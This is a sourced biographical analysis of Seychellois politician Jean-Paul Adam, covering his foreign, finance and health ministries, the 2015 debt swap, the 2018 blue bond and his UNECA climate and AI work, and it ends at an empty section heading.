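# Jean-Paul Adam: from Seychelles cabinet minister to United Nations Africa policy

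## Education, early posts and the foreign ministry, to February 2015

Jean-Paul Adam (born 1977) is a Seychellois politician and United Nations official. Since 2023 he has been Director for Policy, Monitoring and Advocacy in the UN Office of the Special Adviser on Africa (OSAA), which advises the Secretary-General and coordinates UN advocacy on African development. He served in the Seychelles cabinet from June 2010 to January 2020, as minister for foreign affairs, then finance, then health. He then moved to the UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA) in Addis Ababa.

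Seychelles is a country of 115 islands scattered over some 1.4 million square kilometres of the western Indian Ocean. It had about 85,000 people and an army of 500 in 2011, according to AFP's *Seychelles invites China to set up anti-piracy base* (2011). The UN counts it among the small island developing states (SIDS), which share weaknesses such as remoteness, narrow economies and exposure to climate change. Much of Adam's career has centred on the "blue economy", the economic use of the sea (fisheries, shipping, tourism, energy) planned so that marine ecosystems last.

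The president of Seychelles heads the government and chooses its ministers, who need the National Assembly's approval before taking office. James Michel was president throughout Adam's time at the foreign ministry.

Adam went to school in Seychelles, then took a degree in English literature and French at the University of Sheffield and a master's in international political economy at the University of Manchester. Seychelles Nation's *Exclusive interview with outgoing Health Minister Jean-Paul Adam* (2019) gives the fullest list of his early posts. He was a trainee protocol officer at the foreign ministry in 1996 and 1997. The newspaper places the traineeship after his studies, but he turned 19 in 1996, so it more likely came before them. He was a second secretary at the ministry from 2001 to 2004, then worked in the Office of the President as director general of presidential affairs (2006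 to 2007), principal secretary (2007 to 2009) and secretary of state (2009 to 2010). While there, he also lectured part-time on a University of Manchester programme in Seychelles. He swam for Seychelles at the 1992 Barcelona Olympics and later won medals at regional games.

Michel named Adam foreign minister on the evening of 8 June 2010. Accounts differ on when he started. Seychelles Nation gives 9 June, the date of the official press release, and some biographies give 1 July. State House's *President Announces Cabinet Re-Shuffle* (2010) gives 1 July as the start date for a new vice-president and a new "designated minister", not for Adam. His term is best dated from 16 June, when he took the oath, according to State House's *Ministers Adam, Sinon and Athanasius sworn in* (2010). He had just turned 33. He was the youngest minister in the country's history, according to seychelles.hu's *New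 foreign minister ‘will carry on active diplomacy’* (2010), a reposted local newspaper interview.

President Michel had been his own foreign minister since Patrick Pillay retired in 2009. In State House's *Address to the nation on ministerial portfolios*, he asked his successor, Adam, to keep raising the country's profile abroad and to continue its "economic diplomacy". Adam told an interviewer that August that he would do so. By economic diplomacy he meant explaining the country's reforms to partners such as the European Union, China and India, and asking for their support, before they told Seychelles what to do. Most of what follows was therefore government policy that Adam argued for, and it is rarely possible to say which ideas began with him.

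### Too rich for aid

Adam's most frequent argument was about money. In the 2010 interview, he said Seychelles could get plenty of grants during the Cold War, but afterwards donors classed it as a middle-income country and the grants shrank. The government turned to commercial credit, which it could not sustain, and the 2008 financial crisis forced it to restructure the economy.

Adam told Francis Ventura, a young Australian correspondent, that small islands face a "development paradox" (*Interview with Jean-Paul Adam, Foreign Minister of Seychelles*, Ventura 2011). Their income per head is too high for them to qualify for most development assistance, so they borrow on commercial terms. Commercial lenders charge them more because of their isolation, transport costs and risk of disasters, the same handicaps that development finance exists to offset. Adam added that small island developing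 states were on average 33% more vulnerable to external shocks than other developing countries, and that many had debts as large as their annual output. Seychelles had by then cut its external debt by half, to 84% of GDP, and was growing at around 6% a year.

The mechanism is sound within limits, but it is less convincing as a history of Seychelles. Adam said in 2010 that the country "had to" take commercial credit, but a government that loses its grants can also spend less. He did not discuss that option, though he did credit the recovery to the government's own reforms after 2008, which suggests that domestic policy had mattered all along.

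He repeated this complaint at the UN General Assembly in 2014, objecting that the development system still measured progress by GDP per head, which misses both the threats to small islands and their opportunities, according to a summary by the United Nations (2014). He welcomed the results of that year's SIDS conference in Samoa. On climate, he warned that warming of 1.5°C would already harm every country, said that a binding agreement to hold it to 2°C was within reach, and pressed governments to honour their promise of $100 billion a year by 2020. He had left the ministry by the time the Paris Agreement was adopted in December 2015. Income per head was still used to ration cheap finance after he left.

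Adam also rejected the idea that international decisions belong to large countries. In *Shaping international discourse*, an essay he wrote as minister, he pointed to his government's part in preparing the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN targets for 2030. He also announced that Seychelles would seek a seat on the UN Security Council for 2017 and 2018, which the country did not get. He valued the Commonwealth for similar reasons. When Ventura quoted a columnist who had mocked it as a useless social club, Adam answered that it gave small states a stronger voice than they would have alone.

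### Piracy

Somali piracy gave Seychelles an international voice sooner than any development conference did. After warships began patrolling the Gulf of Aden in 2008, the pirates moved into the open ocean, towards the islands. In *Counter-Piracy Programme*, a 2011 brochure from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, Adam said that business for small yachts and charter boats had collapsed "overnight", in the middle of the country's economic reforms.

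The brochure puts the cost of piracy at 4% of GDP or more, which is questionable. It also states that coast guard patrols cost more than $4 million a year in a $100 million economy. That would make GDP less than $1,200 per head for a population of 85,000, yet Adam himself described Seychelles as having one of the highest GDPs per head in its region. The economy was nearer $1 billion, which would put the patrols at about 0.4%. In evidence to the British parliament a year later, he gave the 4% as a decline in GDP, although he had reported growth of around 6% in between. He may have meant output lost to piracy, which could well have reached 4% with tourism and fishing included, but neither document shows a calculation.

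Adam's role in anti-piracy work was to persuade other governments to do more; he did not run the operations. In the 2010 reshuffle, coordination of that work went to a new home affairs ministry under Joel Morgan, who signed the prisoner-transfer agreement with Puntland, a self-governing region of Somalia.

On 2 December 2011, during the first visit to Seychelles by a Chinese defence minister, Adam told reporters that Seychelles had asked China to establish "a military presence" on Mahé, its largest island. AFP reported this as an invitation to build a base. Adam added that it would not be the first foreign force there, since the Americans already flew drones from the islands. Ten days later the Chinese defence ministry replied that it would consider using harbours in Seychelles or elsewhere for supplies. *Navy looks at offer from Seychelles* (Li and Li, 2011) quoted military experts who stressed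 that this did not amount to a base. The reply still came amid growing Indian concern, according to AFP's *China to 'consider' navy stop in Seychelles* (2011). No Chinese base followed. Seychelles had 500 soldiers and good reason to accept patrols from anyone willing to send them, and the partners Adam had listed to Ventura included the EU, NATO, the United States, India and China.

The best record of his case is his evidence to a House of Lords sub-committee reviewing Operation Atalanta, the EU's naval mission against piracy. He was the first witness, on 14 June 2012, according to UK Parliament's *Lords EU Committee holds follow-up inquiry into Somali piracy* (2012). The House of Lords European Union Committee's *Turning the Tide on Piracy, Building Somalia's Future* (2012) reports what he told the peers. He said that fewer attacks were succeeding but ransoms and violence had risen, and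 that the world should not treat piracy as an "acceptable symptom". He also said that intelligence from American surveillance reached forces in the area too slowly, and that the EU could save money in the longer run by building up the region's own forces.

He also said that Seychelles held over 100 pirate prisoners but had prison places for only 60. Sentences normally ran from 10 to 15 years. The country had held some 140 to 150 piracy trials, he said, more than any other. A year earlier, UNODC had counted 64 men in Seychelles, 41 of them convicted, compared with 119 in Kenya and 120 in Yemen. Both sets of figures are very high for so small a country, but they may not count the same thing, so his ranking is hard to confirm.

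Adam's solution was for Seychelles to try pirates and Somalia to imprison those convicted. In May 2011 Puntland's head of prisons assured him that the region would take convicts back, according to Seychelles Nation's *Puntland to accept transfer of convicted Somali pirates* (2011). In February 2012 he and Morgan attended talks in London between Michel and the president of Somaliland, the breakaway north of Somalia. The first 17 prisoners flew to Somaliland on 29 March 2012. In Seychelles Nation's *17 pirates transferred to Somaliland* (2012), Adam said Seychelles had always agreed to prosecute pirates "as long as they would eventually serve out their sentences in Somalia".

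The peers accepted about half of this. They agreed that Seychelles was carrying more than its share and that other states should ease the pressure, and they wanted the delays in passing on intelligence fixed. They had "some doubts" about transfers, worried about breakouts and poorly trained staff, and wanted the EU to help the UN monitor the prisons. The Council of Somali Organisations had told them that courts in the region were convicting minors and that the trials fell short of UN standards. Adam's recorded evidence covers capacity and deterrence but does not address that objection.

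He also pressed for action against the people who financed piracy. He told UNODC that arresting crews had not broken the "business model", and his government demanded action against money laundering, more force at sea and a solution on land. In October 2012 he opened a regional workshop on money laundering with a speech about tracing piracy's backers through their finances (Adam, *Allocution du Monsieur Jean Paul Adam*, 2012). That February, Michel and the British prime minister, David Cameron, had signed a memorandum for a centre in Seychelles to pursue those backers, an agreement Adam presented to the peers as a model (Seychelles Nation, *Anti-piracy fight*, 2012). The centre opened with British sponsorship (MarineLink, *U.K. Sponsored Anti-piracy Centre Opened*). In May 2014 Seychelles became a co-chair, with Japan and the United Arab Emirates, of a working group in the main international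 forum on Somali piracy.

By then the attacks had largely stopped. They fell from 174 in 2010 to 36 in 2012, and the number of ships captured fell from 47 to five, according to *Grand Committee* (2013), Parallel Parliament's transcript of a Lords debate. A British official had credited naval patrols, armed guards and better precautions by shipping companies. Seychelles supplied courts, prison cells and a base for surveillance flights, and the peers commended it for making the naval operation more effective. It is unclear how much Adam's advocacy contributed to that.

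### Making the case for the blue economy

Adam treated piracy and development as one subject. Breaking Travel News' *Seychelles presents piracy experience to House of Lords* reports that he asked the peers to treat the oceans "as a development space" and to take them as seriously as land. Later in 2012, he made the connection at more length to ministers from around the Indian Ocean at a meeting in Gurgaon, India.

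In that speech, *Address by Minister Jean Paul Adam*, Adam argued that the sea is a shared resource, so no state can exploit it well alone. His best example was the seabed between Seychelles and Mauritius. Coastal states can claim rights over the continental shelf beyond their ordinary maritime zones, and disputes over overlapping claims can last for years. The two governments had instead put a joint proposal to the UN to manage the area together, and Adam said they were the first countries to do so. Each gave up the chance of a larger share, but both could expect to benefit sooner. He wanted the same approach to fisheries, with planning for the whole ocean, not just the part each state controls. He also asked for regional shipping lines and more frequent flights.

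Adam's essay gave the blue economy its slogan, that it would turn small island states into "large ocean nations". He listed commercial fishing, mineral exploration and maritime trade among the opportunities, and promised that the blue economy would not undermine sustainable development. He gave no rule in the essay for resolving conflicts between the two, such as when a mineral deposit lies under a fishing ground. As finance minister, he defined the blue economy even more loosely in The Commonwealth's *How small states can unlock blue economy*, counting every kind of business carried on "directly or indirectly" at sea, along with those that supply the ocean or use what comes out of it. Taken alone, that definition would include a trawler fleet that overfished. He did add the condition of sustainability elsewhere, and in Gurgaon he spoke of faster growth that preserved the environment for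 future generations.

The blue economy campaign was Michel's at least as much as Adam's. In *Keynote address by President James Michel*, delivered to a national forum a few weeks after the UN climate summit of September 2014, the president said "We have articulated and propagated this concept", and traced its progress through the Rio summit of 2012, a conference in Abu Dhabi in 2013 and the Samoa meeting of 2014. The speech is a politician's account of his own success, and other island states had been making similar arguments. But the idea was spreading. Indian Ocean foreign ministers took it up at Perth in October 2014, according to Seychelles News Agency's *Indian Ocean Rim Association focuses on taking blue economy forward*.

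Adam changed his emphasis from conservation to ownership when he spoke to African audiences. At Chatham House, the London policy institute, he said that Africa was ready for a blue economy revolution but lacked the technical capacity for it, according to seychelles.hu's *Seychelles stresses Blue Economy's importance for sustainable growth* (2020). In September 2014 he told civil society groups in Seychelles that Africa could "reclaim its oceans" through Agenda 2063, the African Union's fifty-year development plan. He encouraged them to seek places on the Union's civil society council, so that Africans would see more of the benefit (Adam, 2014, *Opening Remarks by Mr. Jean-Paul Adam, Minister for Foreign Affairs*).

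He took the argument to African Union ministers in Addis Ababa in late January 2015. He said Africa's seas should serve African countries and not only "distant nations that covet our fishing or mineral resources". Ports were central to his case. Countries that export only raw materials earn little from them, so he wanted African industry to process goods at the ports before export. He praised the Union for including the blue economy in Agenda 2063 and offered to work with it on ocean research. He also discussed a maritime research centre with Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, head of the African Union Commission. Those talks were still under way when the newspaper report reposted as *Minister Adam calls on Africa to be champions of Blue Economy* (seychelles.hu, 2020), another such repost, first appeared.

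In the same speech he announced that Seychelles was creating a government department for the blue economy. Within days, Michel's next reshuffle, described in Seychelles News Agency's *Four new ministers enter government*, put Adam in charge of it as Minister of Finance, Trade and the Blue Economy from 1 February 2015, subject to the Assembly's approval, and moved Morgan to foreign affairs. The debt swap and the blue bond, which tied the country's borrowing to protecting the sea, came later.

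## Finance, the blue economy and health, 2015 to January 2020

As finance minister, Adam pledged to continue the macroeconomic policy of his predecessor, Pierre Laporte. Public debt had fallen from about 150% of GDP in the 2008 crisis to 60% by July 2014. Adam also inherited nearly finished negotiations for a debt swap, which became the deal he is best known for. In a debt swap, a country buys back or restructures part of its debt and in return spends money on an agreed purpose, in this case marine conservation and climate adaptation.

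The fullest account is *Debt-for-natureSwap* (Dogley, 2024), a case study paid for by the trust that the deal created. Didier Dogley, who was environment minister at the time, was describing his own government's work, but he is frank about how far the result fell short of the plan.

### How the swap worked

Seychelles owed the money to members of the Paris Club, an informal group of creditor governments that negotiate jointly with countries struggling to repay their debts. In 2009, after Seychelles defaulted, the club agreed to cancel 45% of its claims and spread the rest over 18 years. The government and The Nature Conservancy (TNC), a large American conservation charity, hoped to swap $80 million of the remaining debt. Half of that was cheap French lending, and the rest was owed on harder terms to France, Belgium, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom.

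They managed $21.6 million. Germany and Japan declined to take part, and South Africa, a creditor outside the Paris Club, agreed and then dropped out. TNC raised $5 million of the $8 million it needed in grants. The country's recovery was also an obstacle, because creditors sell their claims cheaply only when they doubt the debtor will pay. By 2014 Seychelles' commercial debt was trading at face value, and the governments that did sell accepted a discount of just 6.5%.

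The money moved in four steps:

1. TNC lent $15.2 million at 3% interest and collected $5 million in grants from foundations. It could not lend to a government directly, according to *Evaluating the World’s First Sovereign Blue Bond* (2024), a study based on interviews in Seychelles, so the money went to a new body, the Seychelles Conservation and Climate Adaptation Trust (SeyCCAT).
2. The trust lent the combined $20.2 million to the government.
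3. The government paid this to the creditors, who gave up $21.6 million of claims.
4. The government gave the trust two promissory notes, together worth $21.6 million. It repays $15.2 million over ten years, which the trust passes on to TNC. It repays the other $6.4 million over 20 years, and that money stays in Seychelles. Both notes carry 3% interest.

The smaller note brings in about $430,000 a year. Of this, $280,000 pays for grants and running costs, and $150,000 goes into an endowment that the trust cannot draw on until 2035. The designers expected the endowment to reach $6.6 million by then.

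Seychelles owed as much after the swap as before it, since the $1.4 million discount went into the smaller note as conservation money and did not reduce the debt. The government still gained because it had longer to pay, could pay the smaller note in rupees, and was sending part of its debt service to a local trust.

When the debt buyback closed in March 2016, Adam told reporters its advantage was that interest would "benefit local projects instead of international creditors", according to Bonnelame (2016), in *Seychelles buys back $21 million in debt from Paris Club*. That is true of the smaller note, but payments on the larger one still go to an American lender. He overstated the deal when he also said "we no longer owe the Paris Club". It covered only payments due to the participating creditors up to mid-2022, according to seychelles.hu's *Seychelles closes landmark buyback of Paris Club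 debt* (2020), a repost of the government's notice.

Published figures for the swap vary because the deal shrank over time. In February 2015 the government announced a swap of about $30 million at a 5% discount. A project summary from the Convention on Biological Diversity gives $29.6 million at a 5.4% discount, the amount TNC could have bought with the $28 million it then planned to provide. The closing notice lists $21.4 million, slightly below the figure Dogley and the trust use.

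### Who protected 30% of the sea?

In return, Seychelles promised to protect 30% of its exclusive economic zone, the waters in which it controls fishing and mining. Before the swap, it had protected less than 1%. The promised area was about 410,000 square kilometres, which is larger than Germany. Half would be closed to fishing, mining and all other extraction, and the other half would allow some sustainable use. The loan agreement set binding deadlines of 15% by the end of 2016, 22.5% by the end of 2018 and 30% by the end of 2020.

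Adam's official biography, on the UN Office of the Special Adviser on Africa's *Leadership* page, credits him with negotiating the swap in 2015 and adds that it "placed 30 per cent of Seychelles oceanic space under protection", but both claims need qualifying.

The government made the 30% pledge in June 2012, alongside the UN's Rio+20 summit, on condition that it could raise $2.5 million a year to manage the area. Adam was foreign minister then, but Dogley attributes the pledge to the government without singling him out. Officials approached TNC the same year, according to *Financing marine conservation from restructured debt* (Booth and Brooks, 2023). Talks with the Paris Club began in March 2014, and Laporte led them until the final round, according to State House's *Seychelles Signs Landmark Debt Buyback Agreement with The Paris Club*. President Michel had meanwhile won the support of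 French president François Hollande, whose government was to host the 2015 climate summit and wanted successes to show there.

Adam did not start the negotiations or conduct most of them, but he headed the delegation that concluded the deal in Paris in February 2015, within his first month as finance minister, and he signed for Seychelles. Laporte went with him as an adviser. That November, Dogley signed the agreements with individual creditors, including Italy and Belgium, according to seychelles.hu's *Minister Dogley signs bilateral agreements in Paris* (2020). Adam was still minister when the money was paid, and Bonnelame reported that he chaired the new trust.

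Legal protection came five years after the Paris agreement and about two months after Adam left the cabinet. On 26 March 2020 President Danny Faure announced 13 new protected areas, which brought the protected share of Seychelles' waters to 30%, and the environment minister, Wallace Cosgrow, signed the order (Seychelles NATION, *Seychelles30%OceanProtection2020*, 2020). Officials had yet to settle which activities to allow in the new areas, according to *Milestone 3*, a notice from Seychelles MSP, the team drawing up the national plan for the sea. Dogley described that plan as still unfinished in 2024.

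The swap deserves credit for turning a conditional promise into a contract with deadlines, and the government met the last deadline nine months early. It did not supply the $2.5 million a year that the government had asked for in 2012. The smaller note yields about a sixth of that amount.

### Objections to the swap

Most critics object to the debt swap's small size. It covered about 2.5% of what the state owed in mid-2014, and the Transnational Institute (TNI), a left-wing research group in Amsterdam, counts Seychelles among the countries where a swap barely changed the overall debt burden. Booth and Brooks, who are more sympathetic to the swap, reached a similar view. Their interviewees had all worked on the deal or its results, and they judged it better than older swaps in governance and respect for sovereignty, but not in the amount converted, which was small, or the time it took.

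Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on debt swaps compares a debt reduction of only $1.4 million with commitments of $5.6 million for conservation and $3 million for the endowment. This overstates both the added expense to Seychelles and the debt relief. The $8.6 million is 20 years of payments on the smaller note, which replaced debt that Seychelles already had to repay. The government now owes the $1.4 million to the trust, so its debt did not fall by that amount.

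Dogley concedes that the sums were much lower than planned, which he blames on limits on which debts qualified and the difficulty of going first. He also points to the $3.26 million that, by his count, the trust had awarded to 66 projects since 2018, though part of that came from the blue bond. Later swaps were far larger, starting with Belize's $364 million in 2021, so the Seychelles deal looks more successful as a prototype than as debt relief.

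Control of the trust is also disputed. The government deliberately took a minority of seats on the board, which TNC co-chairs, so that no later administration could divert the money. This reassures donors, but critics cited in *Evaluating the World’s First Sovereign Blue Bond* think it gives a foreign charity too much say over Seychelles' waters. Andre Standing, a consultant who works with small-scale fishing groups, goes further in *The financialization of conservation*, where he attacks the whole idea that saving nature must attract investors by earning them a profit. The swap fits his argument less well than the bond that followed, because a quarter of the swap's money was grants and the lender charged 3% interest.

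### The blue bond

A blue bond is a bond whose issuer reserves the proceeds for marine and fisheries projects. On 29 October 2018 Seychelles became the first country to issue one. The bond raised $15 million from three American investors, Calvert Impact Capital, Nuveen and Prudential Financial, according to the World Bank's *Seychelles launches World’s First Sovereign Blue Bond* (2018). It pays 6.5% a year, and the government must repay it in instalments of $5 million in 2026, 2027 and 2028.

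The World Bank guaranteed $5 million of the debt, which it estimated cut the interest rate by at least two percentage points. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects, lent $5 million on easy terms to cover part of the interest. This brought the government's rate down to 2.8%, according to Jackson (2018), in *DEAL*.

The 2.8% rate makes the borrowing look cheaper than it is. On that repayment schedule, interest comes to roughly $8.8 million at 6.5% and $3.8 million at 2.8%. The difference matches the $5 million loan from the GEF, so the lower rate appears to count that loan as a gift, although Seychelles has to repay it, even if on easy terms.

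SeyCCAT received $3 million of the proceeds for grants. The other $12 million went to the Development Bank of Seychelles to lend at 4% to businesses that catch, process or store fish. The state must repay the investors whether or not those businesses succeed.

Adam's UN biographies, including UNECA's *Jean-Paul Adam*, state that he "launched the process" for the bond. This claims less than saying he issued it, but it is hard to confirm. The idea predates his time at the finance ministry, and two accounts of its origin do not mention him. In the World Bank's launch statement, the former head of the Prince of Wales's International Sustainability Unit dated the concept to 2014. The former president, Michel (2026), traces it in *Seychelles’ Blue Bond* to a conversation with the prince in Sri Lanka in November 2013.

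The World Bank approved its guarantee and the GEF's loan in September 2017 (World Bank, *Board Approves over $20 Million for Seychelles’ Sustainable Fisheries and Marine Resources*, 2017), eleven months after Adam left the finance ministry. When Vice-President Vincent Meriton, who by then held the blue economy portfolio, announced the bond in Bali, Maurice Loustau-Lalanne was finance minister and Adam was health minister. Some of the preparation probably took place in 2015 and 2016, when Adam was finance minister, and he may have done much to start it.

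The grants have been popular, but the loans have not worked well. The 2024 evaluation drew on 24 interviews held in Seychelles in 2023. Interviewees praised the grants for paying for local research and for trials of oyster and seaweed farming. In five years, however, the development bank had made only one loan, of $3 million, to an established fish business. Borrowers needed a 10% deposit and collateral worth 1.25 times the loan, and had to complete forms that even people with doctorates complained about. Fishers could get simpler loans from an EU-funded scheme at the same bank.

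Arınç Onat Kılıç, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, heard much the same in about 20 interviews of his own. In Standing's *A conversation with Arınç Onat Kılıç*, he explained that the loans were supposed to help an industry that was losing fishing grounds to the new protected areas, yet local fishers had no part in planning them. Many had no bank account and feared debt. When he asked for the contract with the investors, officials told him it was private. The government had thought of spending the unused money on other things, such as marine energy, but reopening the terms would have been expensive, and the government might have lost the guarantee.

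Standing asked why the donors had not simply given Seychelles the money, and why a country that had swapped debt to ease its burden then borrowed more for the same cause. Dogley writes that the swap raised too little to manage such a large area, so the government had to look elsewhere for money. This is only a partial answer, because it doesn't explain why the government needed a 6.5% bond that depended on so much public support.

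The World Bank defends the bond in *Seychelles* (2025), a case study that stresses cheaper borrowing, a guarantee that nobody had needed to call on, and a world market in blue bonds that had reached $15.25 billion. The unused guarantee is weak evidence, because no principal fell due until 2026. The size of the market is better evidence of the bond's influence, but it doesn't show whether fishers benefited. Lending did pick up slightly, and in 2024 the government's Department of Blue Economy reported two loans approved and two more under consideration. Michel still defends the bond, but he warns against romanticising it and says, much as the critics do, that such bonds need a supply of projects ready for investment. Adam had left the finance ministry two years before the government sold the bond, so it is hard to credit him with its success or blame him for the loan fund's troubles.

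### Health, and the move to the UN

Faure succeeded Michel as president in October 2016 and named Adam Minister for Health and Social Affairs on 28 October. From 15 March 2017 Adam was responsible for health alone. He was health minister for longer than he had been finance minister, but there is much less to judge him by. State House's *Minister Jean-Paul Adam to take on new role in the United Nations* credits him with initiatives on the health effects of climate change but does not name them.

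Adam was no more specific in his parting interview with Seychelles Nation. Asked where he had brought the right changes, he said that finance and health had both made him "read and research extensively" and that he had learned from the professionals around him. He said he had appreciated being able to show the National Assembly the improvements his ministry was making, but did not name them. These remarks are too general to show that he was responsible for any particular health policy or result.

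State House announced on 20 December 2019 that Adam would leave at the end of January for a director's post at UNECA. It presented the appointment as recognition of Seychelles' leadership in sustainable development. In a plainer account published the next day, Adam said that "you have to apply" for UN posts and that people he had worked with abroad had encouraged him to do so.

The timing was awkward for Faure because a presidential election was due in 2020 and the opposition-controlled Assembly seemed unwilling to approve a new minister. According to one rumour, Adam was leaving because he had refused to be Faure's running mate. He called this "completely false" and said he had discussed the UN job with the president more than a year earlier. If so, his departure was more likely planned than the result of a sudden quarrel, though the evidence for that discussion is Adam's own word.

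Adam left the cabinet at the end of January 2020, according to State House, and joined the United Nations that same month, according to his UN biography. Some reference lists keep him at the health ministry until October 2020, when Faure lost the election, which is about nine months too late.

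## Climate, technology and artificial intelligence at UNECA, 2020 to 2023

Adam directed a division of UNECA from January 2020 to June 2023, according to the United Nations' *Mr. Jean-Paul Adam*. UNECA, founded in 1958, is one of the UN's five regional commissions and has 54 member states. It does research, brings governments together and runs projects with them, but it cannot make law or force members to take its advice. Vera Songwe, a Cameroonian economist, was its executive secretary for most of Adam's time there.

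A division director at UNECA leads a team of specialists within a work programme that member governments approve. Adam could organise meetings, send experts to governments that asked for them and choose which arguments to press. Before he left, he told Seychelles Nation that UNECA offered countries "capacity support" along with "framework policies and guidance". UNECA lists among his credentials a debt swap he signed as finance minister, which bound Seychelles. As a director he could only recommend such swaps to other governments.

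### How technology came into the job

State House announced Adam's UNECA post in December 2019 as Director for Climate Change, Environment and Sustainable Development. It expected him to oversee work on the blue and green economy and did not mention technology. Adam did not mention technology either in his parting interview, where he talked about the blue economy and the Sustainable Development Goals. Earlier that month he had spoken, as health minister, at a retreat on climate change that UNECA held in Seychelles for African ambassadors, according to UNECA's *Seychelles hosts ECA-Permanent Representatives retreat focusing on climate change* (2019).

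By July 2020 Adam was director for "Technology, Climate Change and Natural Resources Management", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2020), which reports on UN environmental meetings.

People used his titles loosely, so the different wording isn't evidence that his duties changed. The Seychelles government was still using the original title in August 2021, in a press release that Seychelles Nation published as *President Ramkalawan receives Jean-Paul Adam at State House* (2021). Another release in Seychelles Nation put technology last in the title, and a 2023 interviewer left technology out.

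UNECA was already working on digital policy before Adam arrived. According to UNECA's overview of its AI work, it began supporting Ethiopia's national digital identity programme in 2019, and has since recruited consultants for the programme and helped it obtain software for checking biometric data. Also in 2019, Songwe presented a joint plan with the African Union's commission. Songwe's *ECA-AUC Digital ID Program* listed uses for digital identity ranging from pensions and cash transfers to voting. It is unclear whether the technology staff already belonged to the division Adam took over or joined it at about the time he did.

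For a few years, Adam, a politician known for ocean finance, was in charge of the UNECA team that handled AI. UNECA now lists climate change, food security and natural resources as one area of work and technology, innovation and connectivity as another.

### The case for climate finance

Adam's public arguments in these years were mostly about money for climate action. Before COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021, he gave an interview to Wanjohi Kabukuru of the UN magazine *Africa Renewal*. He named Africa's priorities as climate finance, technology transfer and capacity building, and put finance first because the other two depend on it. A government that cannot pay for solar equipment up front gains little from the right to import it or from engineers trained to run it. He used "technology" to mean the means of cutting emissions and coping with a changing climate,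 and did not mention AI.

He complained mainly that rich countries had still not delivered the $100 billion a year he had pressed them for in 2014. He called this "frankly absurd" when they had mobilised $20 trillion, 200 times as much, against COVID-19. The comparison shows that the money existed, but it is a weaker guide to what donors would agree to, since governments spent most of the $20 trillion on their own citizens. By the OECD's count, donors first reached $100 billion in 2022, two years late.

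Adam thought that even the full sum would be only "a starting point", and he looked to private investors for much of the rest. He recommended green and blue bonds, debt swaps, a fair price for carbon, and "blended finance", in which public money takes on some of the risk to attract private money. He said that Africa had less than 1% of the world market in green and blue bonds, and that using that market properly could turn "billions into trillions". He insisted that none of this should replace the $100 billion.

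This is the least convincing part of his case. Bonds are debt, and in the same interview Adam said that African countries were struggling to service the debts they had. He presented green and blue bonds as a cheaper way to borrow, citing Seychelles as an example, but the Seychelles bond was cheap only because of outside support. Without similar help, a poorer country could expect to pay close to its usual rate. Adam recognised that Africa's private markets were too undeveloped to channel the investment the continent needed, which is one reason to doubt that trillions were within reach.

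Debt swaps fit his argument better, since they change the terms of existing debt. He welcomed the World Bank's interest in a framework for swaps that fund climate adaptation. He asked for measures of development that include more than GDP per head, as he had for Seychelles in 2014.

Adam was more cautious about energy than many climate campaigners. Asked about a "just transition", he said Africa was starting from a lower base and had not yet industrialised, so the move away from fossil fuels could disrupt its societies more. He said that reducing poverty had to come first and that industry's priority was electricity. Renewable power was the cheapest to generate, he said, but some countries might also need to invest in fossil fuels for a steady base supply while they added renewables.

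That is a reasonable position for a continent where hundreds of millions of people have no electricity. But a gas or coal plant can run for decades, and Adam did not say which countries he meant or how long the exception should last.

CNBC Africa's *ECA’s Adam on how to build forward for an African green recovery*, a text published with a television interview, reports Adam as saying that some African countries already spent between 3% and 9% of their budgets on dealing with climate change. It also reports his warning that countries in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, could lose up to 15% of GDP by 2030. The text paraphrases him and gives no source for either number, so both are best treated as rough. On a podcast described by Ahamed-Mikidache in *Climate Action*, he stressed that outsiders should find out what a particular country needs before acting there. At a regional forum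 in Niger in 2023, he blamed lack of investment for Africa's slow progress on access to energy, according to Afrik 21's *FRADD-9*.

Adam got part of what he wanted from COP27, held in Egypt in November 2022. Governments agreed to set up a fund for "loss and damage", meaning climate harm that countries can no longer prevent or adapt to. Adam told Kingsley Ighobor, also of *Africa Renewal*, that the conference had produced "a mixed result", but he called the agreement on loss and damage a "game changer" because it recognised that the most vulnerable countries would need money urgently. Governments had yet to settle who would pay into the fund.

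### An AI centre in Congo

The African Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (ARCAI, or CARIA in French) was UNECA's most ambitious AI project while Adam was there. UNECA and the government of the Republic of Congo signed a memorandum on 4 March 2021 (Journal officiel de la république du Congo, 2025), at the opening of that year's African forum on sustainable development (UNECA, 2022).

Mactar Seck, an economic affairs officer in Adam's division, said in Digital Watch's *ECA plans to establish AI research center in Congo Brazzaville* that the planned centre would build AI tools and products and study the "legal, ethical, economic and societal implications" of AI.

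In August 2021, officials and experts met in Brazzaville for five days to review progress. Léon Juste Ibombo, Congo's minister for telecommunications and the digital economy, wanted faster progress. The participants agreed to aim for a first online course in the first quarter of 2022 and hoped the premises would be ready by then, according to ActuIA, a French news site on AI.

Congo's prime minister, Anatole Collinet Makosso, and Songwe opened the centre on 24 February 2022. Denis Sassou-Nguesso University, named after the country's president, hosted it in Kintélé, on the northern edge of Brazzaville. UNECA said it was funding the centre with partners, and named the UN's industrial development organisation, UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the Jack Ma Foundation among those involved. It did not publish a budget or say how much each would pay.

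UNECA gave inconsistent accounts of how much was ready. The day before the ceremony, it announced that a master's degree in AI and data science "is available" at the centre. The day after, it said in *Congo government applauds ECA as AI research centre goes operational in Brazzaville* (2022) that the centre "will also offer" master's programmes.

Seck's account, reported in ActuIA's *Congo*, supports the second statement. He said online courses had begun on a platform that could take 10,000 students at once, and the university would start teaching the new bachelor's, master's and doctoral courses the following year. He said research on farming, health, industry and the environment was waiting for powerful computers. Voice of Nigeria's *Congo launches first Artificial Intelligence research centre* reports that the authorities planned at least six research projects for 2022 and 2023, but it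 lists only broad fields such as computer vision, machine learning and robotics.

UNECA also called ARCAI the first centre of its kind in Africa, but Rwanda had recently opened an AI centre and others were operating elsewhere on the continent. The claim could only be true in a narrower sense, perhaps as the first centre that a UN body had helped set up to serve all of Africa.

The sharpest doubts at the time were about internet access. At the opening, Songwe told the government that Congo urgently needed fast, affordable and reliable broadband. Julie Owono, who ran the campaign group Internet Without Borders, agreed, saying that Africans spent about 5% of their monthly budget on a gigabyte of data, against an international benchmark of 2%. She also asked governments to go beyond announcements and put "real resources" into research, engineers and mathematics teaching.

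### ARCAI after the opening

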